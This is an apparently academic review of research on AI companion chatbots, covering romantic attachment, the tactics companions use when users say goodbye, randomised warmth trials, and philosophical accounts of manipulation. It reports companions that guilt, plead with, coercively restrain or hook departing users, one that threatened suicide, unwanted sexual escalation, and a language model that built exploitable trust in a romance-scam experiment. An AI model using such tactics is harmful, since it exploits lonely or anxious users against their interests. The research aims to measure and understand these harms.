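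Such messages may engage the impulse to look after someone vulnerable. The clearest experimental evidence comes from a study, described by Knox and colleagues, in which researchers randomly assigned people to switch off a robot that either did or did not plead to stay on. People were more likely to leave the robot on if it pleaded, and they often gave compassion as their reason. This supports the idea that a machine's apparent fear can change behaviour, although people met the robot only briefly and had no romantic relationship with it.

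Affection that comes and goes might also strengthen a bond. In gambling and in animal experiments, rewards that arrive unpredictably can sustain a behaviour longer than rewards that arrive every time. One woman's companion blocked her after arguments, and she had to win it back. The arguments used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make peace. She might have kept trying because she could never tell when its affection would return.

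This remains a hypothesis. None of the companion studies described here varied how predictable a chatbot's affection was, and several of Chen and Hiniker's participants instead praised a companion that was always positive. A fair test would randomly assign people to either a steady or an erratic chatbot, with both equally warm on average.

### Romantic and sexual escalation

Either side can turn a conversation romantic. A woman who used Claude and Gemini received an essay that ended by thanking "my human partner". She asked what this meant, the chatbot asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, mostly on general-purpose chatbots, and none reported setting out to find romance. Some said the chatbot had suddenly begun calling them its wife or husband.

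People tend to like those who show that they like them, so a chatbot that claims to return a user's love may encourage the user to feel it. The declaration also gives the relationship a name, and the user may then interpret ordinary attentiveness as love. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on research about people and on users' memories of how their relationships with chatbots began.

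In another case, a DeepSeek user declared her feelings, and the chatbot told her to love someone in the real world. She kept telling it that its refusals hurt her, and after three or four days it agreed to be her partner. Someone who read only the later messages would see the chatbot declaring its love and would not know that it had first refused.

Sexual escalation sometimes put users off. One woman complained that her companion turned every topic into sex, and it answered that sexuality was part of its nature. Another told hers to stop, and it apologised but then started again. Other users had come to the apps for sexual conversation and asked for it directly. A system that learned from average reactions could therefore be wrong about what any one person wanted.

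### Resistance to leaving

The strongest evidence about a specific tactic concerns the moment when a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all by searching three collections of conversations. They found farewells in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in each of the other two collections. More than half of the longest conversations contained one. A farewell is therefore a recognisable signal that an involved user is about to leave.

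The researchers then collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six companion apps. To simulate each user, they had GPT-4o write the user's side of four exchanges, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two researchers classified the replies and agreed on almost all of them.

On PolyBuzz, 59% of the replies were counted as manipulative, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The widely quoted 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

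The manipulative replies used six tactics. De Freitas and colleagues tested five of them in experiments, using replies taken from the audit:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming that leaving would hurt the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
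| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hinting that the user will miss something | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | – | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | – | – | 0.23 | 46 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could use more than one tactic. The last two columns come from separate experiments with different participants.

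In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. They then had to say goodbye, and the program answered with a randomly assigned reply. They could end the conversation with a button or continue for up to ten minutes. All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did.

The hint about "one more thing" had the largest effect. People who received it sent 3.60 further messages on average and stayed for 98 seconds, against 0.23 messages and 16 seconds for people who received a friendly goodbye. The paper describes this as up to 14 times more messages. The multiple is so large because the second group hardly ever wrote again, but the tactic added an average of only 3.37 messages and 82 seconds.

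Many of these extra messages were attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. The person was polite in 43%, sometimes after the companion had described grabbing them by the arm, and about 15% contained a negative reaction, such as calling the message creepy. A company that counted every further message as a success would reward the chatbot even when the user was repeating a goodbye or complaining.

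Participants also rated how they felt when the reply arrived. The hint was associated with curiosity, and all five tactics were associated with anger. Anger was associated with more messages but not with more time. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people continued. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself because the researchers randomised the replies, not the feelings.

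A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gave firmer support for curiosity as the explanation. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment about the same. It worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. The tactic therefore does not depend on an established bond, and staying to hear one more thing is poor evidence of attachment.

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app. Coercive and needy replies made them much more inclined to stop using the app, criticise it to others and think the company deserved to be sued. Pressing for an answer had a smaller effect. People recognised the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more likely to say they would leave the app. So the most effective tactic caused little backlash, although these readers had no relationship with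 the companion and saw only one message. Regular users who heard "one more thing" every night might tire of it.

The paper's summary describes 3,300 nationally representative adults, but the final samples total 3,458, and only the second and third were nationally representative. The study is a working paper, and *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* still cited it as a preprint in September 2026.

The evidence on ending a relationship, as opposed to a single conversation, also comes from interviews. Seven of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had broken up with a companion, and five of the seven went back. One companion threatened to kill itself if the user left, which frightened her out of trying another AI relationship. Those who explained why they had returned mostly said they were lonely or had nobody to share things with. Their return shows how much they missed the companion, but it isn't evidence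 that anything the companion said at the end brought them back.

### The same reply to two different users

Suppose two people, only one of whom is high in attachment anxiety, tell a companion chatbot they are going to bed, and it answers, "Please don't leave, I need you!" What follows is inference, because none of these studies measured attachment anxiety and then randomly assigned a clingy reply.

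The anxious user fears rejection, so the plea may relieve her by suggesting that the companion will not leave first. It may also make the bond seem threatened, in which case she stays to repair it. She might send several reassuring messages and return early the next morning. The other user, who was not worried about the relationship, may see only an unreasonable demand. He says good night again, and after a few such evenings he deletes the app.

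The average results fit this explanation but do not confirm it. In the first experiment, people who received this plea sent 0.93 further messages on average, with a standard deviation of 2.20. Since nobody can send fewer than zero messages, so wide a spread means that many people sent few or none while some sent a lot. Those who sent a lot might have been anxious, but they might also have been polite, amused or angry. Message counts were also uneven after the neutral goodbye, so the uneven spread alone doesn't show that one group was more susceptible to the plea.

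In the trial by Fang and colleagues, users who were already dependent ended up less dependent with an engaging voice than with text. This is a reason not to assume that anxious people would respond as described, although the comparison is limited because a warm voice differs from a plea and initial dependence differs from attachment anxiety.

If the inference is right, targeting would help most with needy replies, because they drive many people away. The hint about "one more thing" held people's attention without making them want to leave, so a system could use it on everyone. An auditor checking for targeting should therefore focus on pleas and jealousy, even though they may work less well on average than an appeal to curiosity.

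### Where a clinging reply comes from

A companion chatbot could write "please don't leave" because of its training, its written persona, the app's design, or the user, and the message alone is not enough to tell which.

A chatbot that pleads with users to stay may have learned in training that pleas earn further messages, or it may be imitating jealous lovers in the fiction and online forums on which developers first trained it. Knox and colleagues list both possibilities and call their causal claims speculative. They also quote a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to a married reporter that he was really in love with it. Bing was a search product, so a chatbot can be clingy without being marketed as a companion. Training on user reactions can also have the opposite effect. Meta's assistant learned from users' heart reactions to say goodbye too often.

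Another user had written the persona of the companion that threatened suicide, modelling it on a possessive man in a novel that the woman who dated it had not read. Character.AI has also offered a character called "possessive boyfriend", and a model that plays such a part convincingly may simply be following instructions. In the farewell audit, the researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so differences between the apps partly reflect which characters their users had made.

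A limit on free messages can lead a user to pay to continue a quarrel with the chatbot, and a notification can deliver a jealous message after the user has closed the app. Developers can add or remove these interface features without changing the language model. Auditing them requires different methods from testing a chatbot's replies.

*The user.* Lee and colleagues found that some people write detailed instructions for how their companion should behave. Others shape it indirectly, and one participant thought her companion flirted because it mirrored her own manner. A user might ask for a partner who hates to see her leave, and then enjoy its pleas to stay. Some interviewees preferred to let a personality emerge without steering it, but a chatbot can still pick up a style from their messages.

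These causes can also combine. A model trained to keep conversations going might play a jealous character more intensely than an untrained one, and the user's replies could encourage it further. Flourish's clean record shows that an app can let people leave, but it differs from the other apps in purpose, design and probably training, so its record can't show which difference mattered. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour they found came from optimisation, developers' instructions or later training.

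An investigator has to change one possible cause at a time to separate their effects. Removing the persona while keeping the model shows how much the persona contributes, and starting a new account with no custom instructions removes the user's influence. Comparing the model before and after training on feedback isolates the effect of that training only if the persona, app and user messages stay the same. The farewell audit used new accounts or fresh conversations and only four exchanges, which reduced the influence of earlier use. It therefore could not show whether the apps would have sent more pleading messages to an anxious user after months of use.

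## What controlled experiments show about attachment

Chatbots that behave as if they want a relationship make people somewhat more attached to them. The strongest evidence comes from a four-week trial in which Kirk and colleagues randomly gave UK adults warmer or colder versions of the same chatbot. The warmer versions increased attachment even though the researchers did not match them to users' personalities, but the trial did not measure romantic feeling. Other trials have produced weaker or less consistent results.

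### Adjusting warmth with a steering vector

The simplest way to make a chatbot warmer is to tell it to be warm, but a user can undo this by asking for a different style. Chatbots given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking behaviour when simulated users did this mid-conversation. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a behaviour.

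A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector v is another list of the same length. At layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, the researchers replaced the activations A with

A + λv.

The number λ sets the strength. A positive λ makes the chatbot more relationship-seeking, a negative λ makes it more formal and distant, and zero leaves it unchanged. The researchers could therefore vary the chatbot's warmth in small steps.

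To find v, they used about 16,000 examples written by language models. Each paired a relationship-seeking reply, r₊, with a relationship-avoiding one, r₋. The relationship-seeking replies contained such things as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and expressed investment in the user. Training adjusted v to reduce the average of

−log σ(β log[π(r₊ | A + v)/π(r₊ | A)] − β log[π(r₋ | A + v)/π(r₋ | A)]).

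Here π(r | A) is the probability that the model writes reply r given activations A, σ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The first ratio measures how much the vector raises the probability of the warm reply, and the second does the same for the cold one. Without a vector, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. A vector that made the warm reply 100 times as likely and the cold one one-hundredth as likely would reduce the loss to about 0.34. In half the training steps, the researchers subtracted v and favoured the cold reply, so that adding the vector would make replies warmer and subtracting it would make them colder.

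In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the chatbot seemed steadily warmer as λ rose, while its replies stayed about equally coherent. But steering also made the chatbot more flattering, raising its score on sycophancy tests from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but its warmer chatbots were probably more flattering too, so some of the effects may be due to flattery.

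### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The trial used five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), with about 400 people assigned to each. Of the 2,028 adults who enrolled, 1,996 began the conversations, which took place every weekday and lasted five to ten minutes. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

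Another 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers recruited them from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between the two studies are less reliable than comparisons within either one.

Every Friday, participants in the longer study rated their agreement with statements about the chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. A single statement measured separation distress: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." The main analysis compared the two warmer versions with the two colder ones.

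| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Difference, warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood by and connected to it | +10.34 |
| Relying on it or wanting its advice | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
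| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |

Most of these effects are modest, and they come from comparing warm chatbots with unusually cold ones. A comparison with ordinary chatbots would probably show smaller effects, because ordinary chatbots are already fairly warm. Kirk and colleagues had another model score replies from 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median model from 2025 behaved like their chatbot at λ = 0.28.

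Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive emotion and claims of human experience put people off, much as an almost-human robot can. Enjoyment and attachment peaked at the same strength, so a developer who trained a chatbot only to please people could end up close to the strength that produced the most attachment, without knowing anything about individual users.

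If the average response peaks at moderate warmth, everyone might prefer moderate warmth, or some people might respond best to a very warm chatbot and others to a reserved one. The average curve does not distinguish these cases, but a system would gain much more from targeting individuals in the second.

Memory made little difference to most outcomes. It moved people about three points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend, but it did not make conversations more engaging. Participants did notice it, rating the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations at 83.6 when it had one and 33.0 when it did not. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warmer version were more likely to think it remembered them, by about 13 points. A warm manner can therefore create the impression of being remembered, which may help explain why users in interviews say that remembered details drew them in.

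### Falling enjoyment and rising distress

In the first session, people found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the colder versions rose by 0.19. A company that trained on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much users would enjoy a warm chatbot a month later.

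Separation distress rose instead, by 1.92 points a week on average and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed. They became sadder to leave a chatbot even as they enjoyed it less. Researchers see the same separation of wanting from liking in some addictions.

Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, which makes it harder to interpret. A bond may have grown steadily and become apparent only as separation approached, as attachment theory would predict. Participants may also simply have been sad that a month-long daily activity was ending.

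The researchers also tested whether attachment affected behaviour. They told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish the study immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Still, 44% of participants said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 against 35.9).

The odds of saying goodbye to the chatbot were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of people said goodbye after one session. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, so the warmer and colder versions did not differ significantly overall. The test therefore provides stronger evidence for an effect of repeated use than for an effect of warmth.

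Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's enjoyment and separation distress rose or fell during the month. Both rose for 45% of participants. Another 23% enjoyed the chatbot less but became more distressed at leaving it, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, an increase of about four percentage points. When they compared warm, emotional conversations with cold, political ones, they estimated one additional person for every 11.

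These figures are not rates of addiction. The classification depends on whether a person's ratings rose or fell, so a small change could count, and people with the dependency pattern may have had no problems from using the chatbot. The researchers did not report whether attachment anxiety made the pattern more likely.

Warmth had no detectable effect on psychosocial health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and one for loneliness and social connection. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out a large average benefit or harm over a month. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

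### Why other trials found less

In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also varied whether conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice ended slightly less dependent on ChatGPT than people who used text. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The earlier finding that an engaging voice reduced dependence among people who were already dependent should therefore carry little weight.

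Heavier users ended the trial lonelier and more dependent. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness or dependence rather than a cause.

The link between attachment tendencies and later loneliness covers all versions of the chatbot together, so it does not show that an engaging voice affected people with stronger tendencies more than others. The questionnaire measured a general tendency to become attached, so its score is not a measure of attachment anxiety.

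An exploratory result from the first version is more relevant to romance. Participants whose chatbot's voice suggested the opposite gender ended 0.16 points more emotionally dependent. The researchers assigned the voices at random, which makes it less likely that the result reflects people choosing a voice they found attractive. However, they did not measure attraction, and they describe such findings as a guide for future research.

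Two differences may explain why Kirk and colleagues found clearer effects. Their chatbots ranged from deliberately cold to very warm, whereas the MIT trial by Fang and colleagues compared versions of ChatGPT that could all be supportive. The MIT questionnaire also measured a more serious form of dependence, including distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. Mild attachment might barely affect scores on this measure, which averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

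Unlike those two trials, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* included people who used no chatbot. Researchers asked 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the perceived effect on their relationships. Replika users had a greater desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

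Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 people in the Replika group (22%) said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 in the word-game group (62%) who said they had kept playing. Most people assigned a companion evidently do not become hooked on it. However, six people were still using Replika at the follow-up, and the trial was too small to show whether they differed from everyone else.

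The researchers divided the Replika users into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The more vulnerable group did not report a greater effect on their relationships with others. This is some evidence against the idea that vulnerable people always react more strongly, but the comparison did not measure attachment to Replika and could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups this small.

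People who began with a stronger desire for company were more likely to see human qualities in Replika (rank correlation 0.40). Loneliness had almost no correlation with seeing those qualities, so a message such as "I want someone to talk to right now" might be more useful for identifying receptive users than signs of long-term isolation.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* also describes two earlier experiments. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), 89 people had daily personal conversations with general-purpose chatbots or Pi, while 60 used AI and the internet as usual. Attachment rose in the first group, but dependency did not. In a study by Croes and Antheunis (2021), 118 people talked to an older chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. They liked it less over time and did not come to regard it as a friend. Repeated conversation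 alone is not enough to create attachment, and results from older chatbots may be a poor guide to current ones.

### Trust in a romance scam

Most trials avoid trying to make participants emotionally vulnerable, but romance-baiting scammers do so deliberately, building intimacy over weeks before persuading victims to invest in a fraud. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could carry out the early, trust-building part of such a scam.

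In one experiment, researchers told 22 participants that they would exchange messages with two people over seven days. One partner was a human operator, and the other was a language model that imitated human texting habits. Participants trusted the model significantly more (p = 0.007) and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's.

The experiment was small and measured trust, which can exist without romantic feeling. Participants also believed that both partners were human, and people who know that a companion is software might be less willing to trust it. Still, the result shows that a model can build exploitable trust over a week when its designers want it to, without first learning from feedback.

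Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of whom had been trafficked. Operators screened potential victims for money and for signs of susceptibility, including loneliness, and dropped those who seemed unpromising. One survivor recalled training in how to provide "emotional value" and in a personality test. Human scammers therefore already target people by their traits to gain their affection. They evidently think this works, but nobody in the study compared targeted courtship with the same courtship of people chosen at random.

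### Grief when a companion changes

Outside experiments, some of the clearest evidence of strong bonds comes from how users reacted when companies changed their companions. In 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and some users found that a partner of months or years suddenly rejected them. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts written before and after this change, and before and after OpenAI later replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both updates provoked anger and sadness, but Replika users expressed more grief and were more likely to write as though the companion they knew had disappeared. In both groups, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner expressed worse mental health and more longing for the old version.

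Other studies describe similar reactions. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes interviews with 25 Replika users in Norway. Updates and technical faults damaged these users' trust and sometimes ended the relationship. The review also includes a Spanish study of a Replika forum, where users compared the loss to losing a lifeline. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the grief and anger after the 2023 change with withdrawal, but does not treat them as a clinical diagnosis.

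A company-wide update affects users at a time they did not choose, so a sudden rise in grief afterwards is probably a reaction to the loss. But this does not show how the bond arose. A grieving user may have responded to the app's tactics, asked for a romantic partner from the start, or turned to the app after losing someone. People who post about a loss are also likely to feel it more strongly than those who quietly delete the app.

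### Whether the bond is attachment

Psychologists disagree about what to call these relationships. De Freitas argues that users display all four markers of attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They concluded that the studies did not demonstrate either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

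Their objection is partly about words, since neither frequent use nor reliance on a chatbot for comfort is enough to establish attachment or addiction. Addiction would require loss of control, neglect of other parts of life, or continued use despite serious harm. Dolan notes that the review is not exhaustive. The reviewers had lost the detailed records of their original search and had to recheck the included studies.

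The objection partly applies to De Freitas's case, because no single group in his evidence showed all four markers towards the same companion. Interviews with 14 Replika users showed daily contact, forum posts and surveys showed distress, and experiments showed relief from loneliness. The Kirk trial comes closer because it tracked separation distress and reliance in the same people, but it measured distress with one mild statement.

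The opposing claim is also only partly supported, because a lack of adequate measurements does not show that attachment is absent, and habit alone does not easily explain grief after an update. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes 334 forum posts and comments in which users reported symptoms such as constant preoccupation and failed attempts to quit. These reports come from people who already thought they had a problem, so they suggest that such cases exist but do not show how common they are.

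Better measures could settle much of the dispute. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires on AI dependence may confuse emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool. Someone who would struggle to work without ChatGPT could then receive a high score without caring about it. Researchers would need to study the four markers separately, in the same people, and with tests that an ordinary habit would not pass:

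| Marker | Evidence so far | A more decisive test |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity maintenance | Users talk to companions daily and report feeling close to them | Offer people something they value in exchange for a week without contact |
| Separation distress | Sadness ratings and posts after updates | Suspend access at random, and compare the reaction with losing a favourite game |
| Safe haven | Conversations with a companion briefly relieve loneliness | After a stressful task, let people choose between their companion, a friend and an unfamiliar chatbot |
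| Secure base | In a six-week study, students with a wellness companion felt more connected to their university | Test whether access makes people more willing to attempt difficult things alone |

Comparing a person's usual chatbot with an unfamiliar one is important because attachment is a bond with a particular figure. If an unfamiliar chatbot with the same abilities comforts the person just as well, they may depend on the service without being attached to their usual chatbot. To test for addiction, researchers would also need to record failed attempts to cut down and the activities that chatbot use displaces.

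None of these tests would identify romance, since people also have attachment bonds with parents and friends. A study of romantic attachment would also have to measure attraction, longing and the desire for an exclusive relationship. According to Singapore Management University, a systematic review of romantic relationships with AI found few relevant studies. The experiment with answers written by a language model measured romantic interest, but it did not follow a relationship over time or adapt the answers to each participant's traits.

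### Testing whether traits change the effect

Existing trials support the claim that a chatbot raises markers of attachment when it shows relationship-seeking behaviour towards every user. They have not tested whether tailoring its behaviour to a person's traits induces romantic attachment.

Even a trial as large as the one by Kirk and colleagues could easily miss a difference between types of user. They estimated that warmer chatbots raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.83 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.20 to 8.46. This implies a standard error of about 1.34 points. If a share q of participants is susceptible, the standard error of the difference between the effect on them and the effect on others is roughly

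1.34/√(q(1 − q)).

To have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual level of significance, a difference in warmth's effect between two groups must be about 2.8 times its standard error. If half the participants were high in attachment anxiety, the difference would have to be about 7.5 points, for example if warmth raised demand by 9.6 points in the anxious half and 2.1 points in the other. If only 2% were susceptible, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, it would have to be about 27 points. A moderate difference between groups could therefore go undetected in a representative sample, even if the average effect were clear.

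Researchers could make the test more sensitive by recruiting equal numbers of people with high and low attachment anxiety before randomly assigning a tactic, such as extra reassurance. This would show whether the tactic works better on anxious people, but not whether a system is more effective when it chooses tactics for each user.

To test whether matching tactics to a user's anxiety increases romantic attachment, researchers would need to compare two versions of the chatbot. One would choose tactics according to each participant's anxiety, and the other would use the same tactics equally often but assign them at random. Both groups would receive the same total amount of warmth, so any difference in romantic attachment would come from the matching. To test whether a system can learn the matching from feedback, researchers would have to train it on some users' reactions and try it on new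 users. Such a trial would deliberately risk making anxious people fall in love with software, so an ethics committee might allow only mild tactics and a short trial with close monitoring. Mild tactics and a short trial would make a real effect harder to detect.

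## When persuasion becomes manipulation

A trial could show that matching tactics to users' anxiety creates stronger romantic attachment, but deciding whether that influence is manipulative also requires a standard for what influence is acceptable.

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from *rational persuasion*, which gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves, and from *coercion*, which leaves them only one acceptable choice. A companion persuades when it says, "You told me you sleep badly after late chats, so let's stop here." It comes close to coercion when it threatens to delete years of saved conversations unless the user subscribes tonight.

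A joke that cheers someone up is neither persuasion nor coercion, and plenty of such influence is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics commonly called manipulative, including inducing guilt, nagging, making someone doubt their own judgement and threatening to withdraw friendship. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common, and some doubt that any definition could cover them all.

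### Four accounts of manipulation

One account holds that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example is an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. Ordinary manipulation rarely works this way. Someone who cancels a holiday because a parent made them feel guilty has thought about the parent's feelings and acted on those thoughts. This strict version would also exclude almost every companion chatbot, since users read its messages and think about them. A looser version counts any influence that works through something other than reasons. It would include almost every companion chatbot, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would also include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a date.

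The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. In *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. An AI companion that makes a user feel guilty for going to bed would also be manipulative under this definition.

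Pressure is the hardest case for this account. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may believe nothing false and feel nothing inappropriate. In a later account, from 2025, Noggle therefore treats manipulation as causing a mistake of any kind. On this view, people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia*. But the parent may have sensibly judged that buying the phone was worth it for some peace, and in that case did not make this mistake.

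Philosophers also disagree about who decides what is faulty. In Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty, while others apply an objective standard. Only the objective standard is easy to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot may not regard anything as faulty.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Covertly means that the person is not aware of the influence and could not easily discover it. This definition fits secret targeting well, but some manipulation is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, repeats the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of an employee who wants to beat a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to a promotion. He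 keeps offering her drinks, makes no secret of why, and gets the promotion after she relapses.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that she either could not resist, in which case he coerced her, or could have resisted and made a bad decision of her own, but this seems to excuse him too easily. Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices. Whether a salesman manipulated a customer would then depend partly on how alert the customer was, and governments might decide to educate customers instead of restraining salesmen.

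In his own account, Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. For example, a good-night message in a companion app would be manipulative if the designer added it to bring users back the next day, without caring whether it reminded tired users why they should sleep, but not if the designer chose it for that reminder.

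This account counts much of commerce as manipulation, since sellers often don't care whether an advertisement reveals a buyer's reasons. Klenk accepts this but denies that manipulation is always wrong, because parents often influence small children in the same way. Machines pose a more serious difficulty. Klenk suggests that most of them may be unable to understand what a reason is, which would make all their influence careless. The term "manipulation" would then no longer distinguish a chatbot that exploits loneliness from a navigation app that recommends a turn. His test is more useful when applied to the people who built the system and the process that selected its behaviour.

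### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adapts these ideas to systems that may manipulate people without any designer intending it. The paper describes four properties on which a definition could depend and explains what is difficult about each, but does not offer a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. Researchers can draw this as a diagram of causes and effects. For a companion trained on return visits, one path would be:

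reply → user's attachment → return the next day → reward.

The system has an incentive to increase the user's attachment because doing so can raise its reward. It would not have this incentive if the reward depended only on whether an annotator judged a reply factually correct. But an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on it, and a chatbot without this incentive may still imitate manipulative characters from novels.

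*Intent* is harder to apply to a machine. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to distinguish a systematic pattern from one odd reply that occurs by chance. They do not claim that such a system is conscious, and they insist that its designers are still responsible for what it does.

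Several tests could stand in for intent. Henry Ashton, a co-author of the paper, based one on criminal law. Under his test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A companion trained to retain users could meet three of these conditions fairly easily, because it could have replied differently, the company records which users return, and it is rewarded when they do. Researchers would probably have to interpret its internal activity to show that it foresees the result.

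Another test is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If pleas stopped bringing users back and further training then removed the pleas, that would be evidence that training had been selecting them for their effect on users. Without further training, the deployed model might keep pleading, because it does not necessarily keep learning. An investigator may therefore find something like intent in the combination of model, reward and repeated releases, but not in the model alone.

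If neither test works, we can consider the designers' carelessness instead of the machine's intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that an algorithm is manipulative when its designers did not take enough care to prevent manipulation. Under this standard, a company that rewarded its chatbot for retaining users and never checked how it did so could be at fault, even if nobody there wanted lonely people to fall in love.

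*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. A user may know that a companion is software, but not that the company trained it on return visits, or that its displays of affection depend on how lonely she seems. Carroll and colleagues do not think there is a general answer to which of these facts she must be unaware of for the system to count as covert. Interviewing users is unreliable, since asking whether a chatbot changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

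Deciding whether a system harms someone requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and choosing that comparison is partly a moral judgment. An AI companion could seem to help a lonely user if the alternative is having no company, but to harm her if the alternative is a companion that encourages her to see friends. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. But that definition would include a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn, which is useful only because it changes what they know.

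### Five cases

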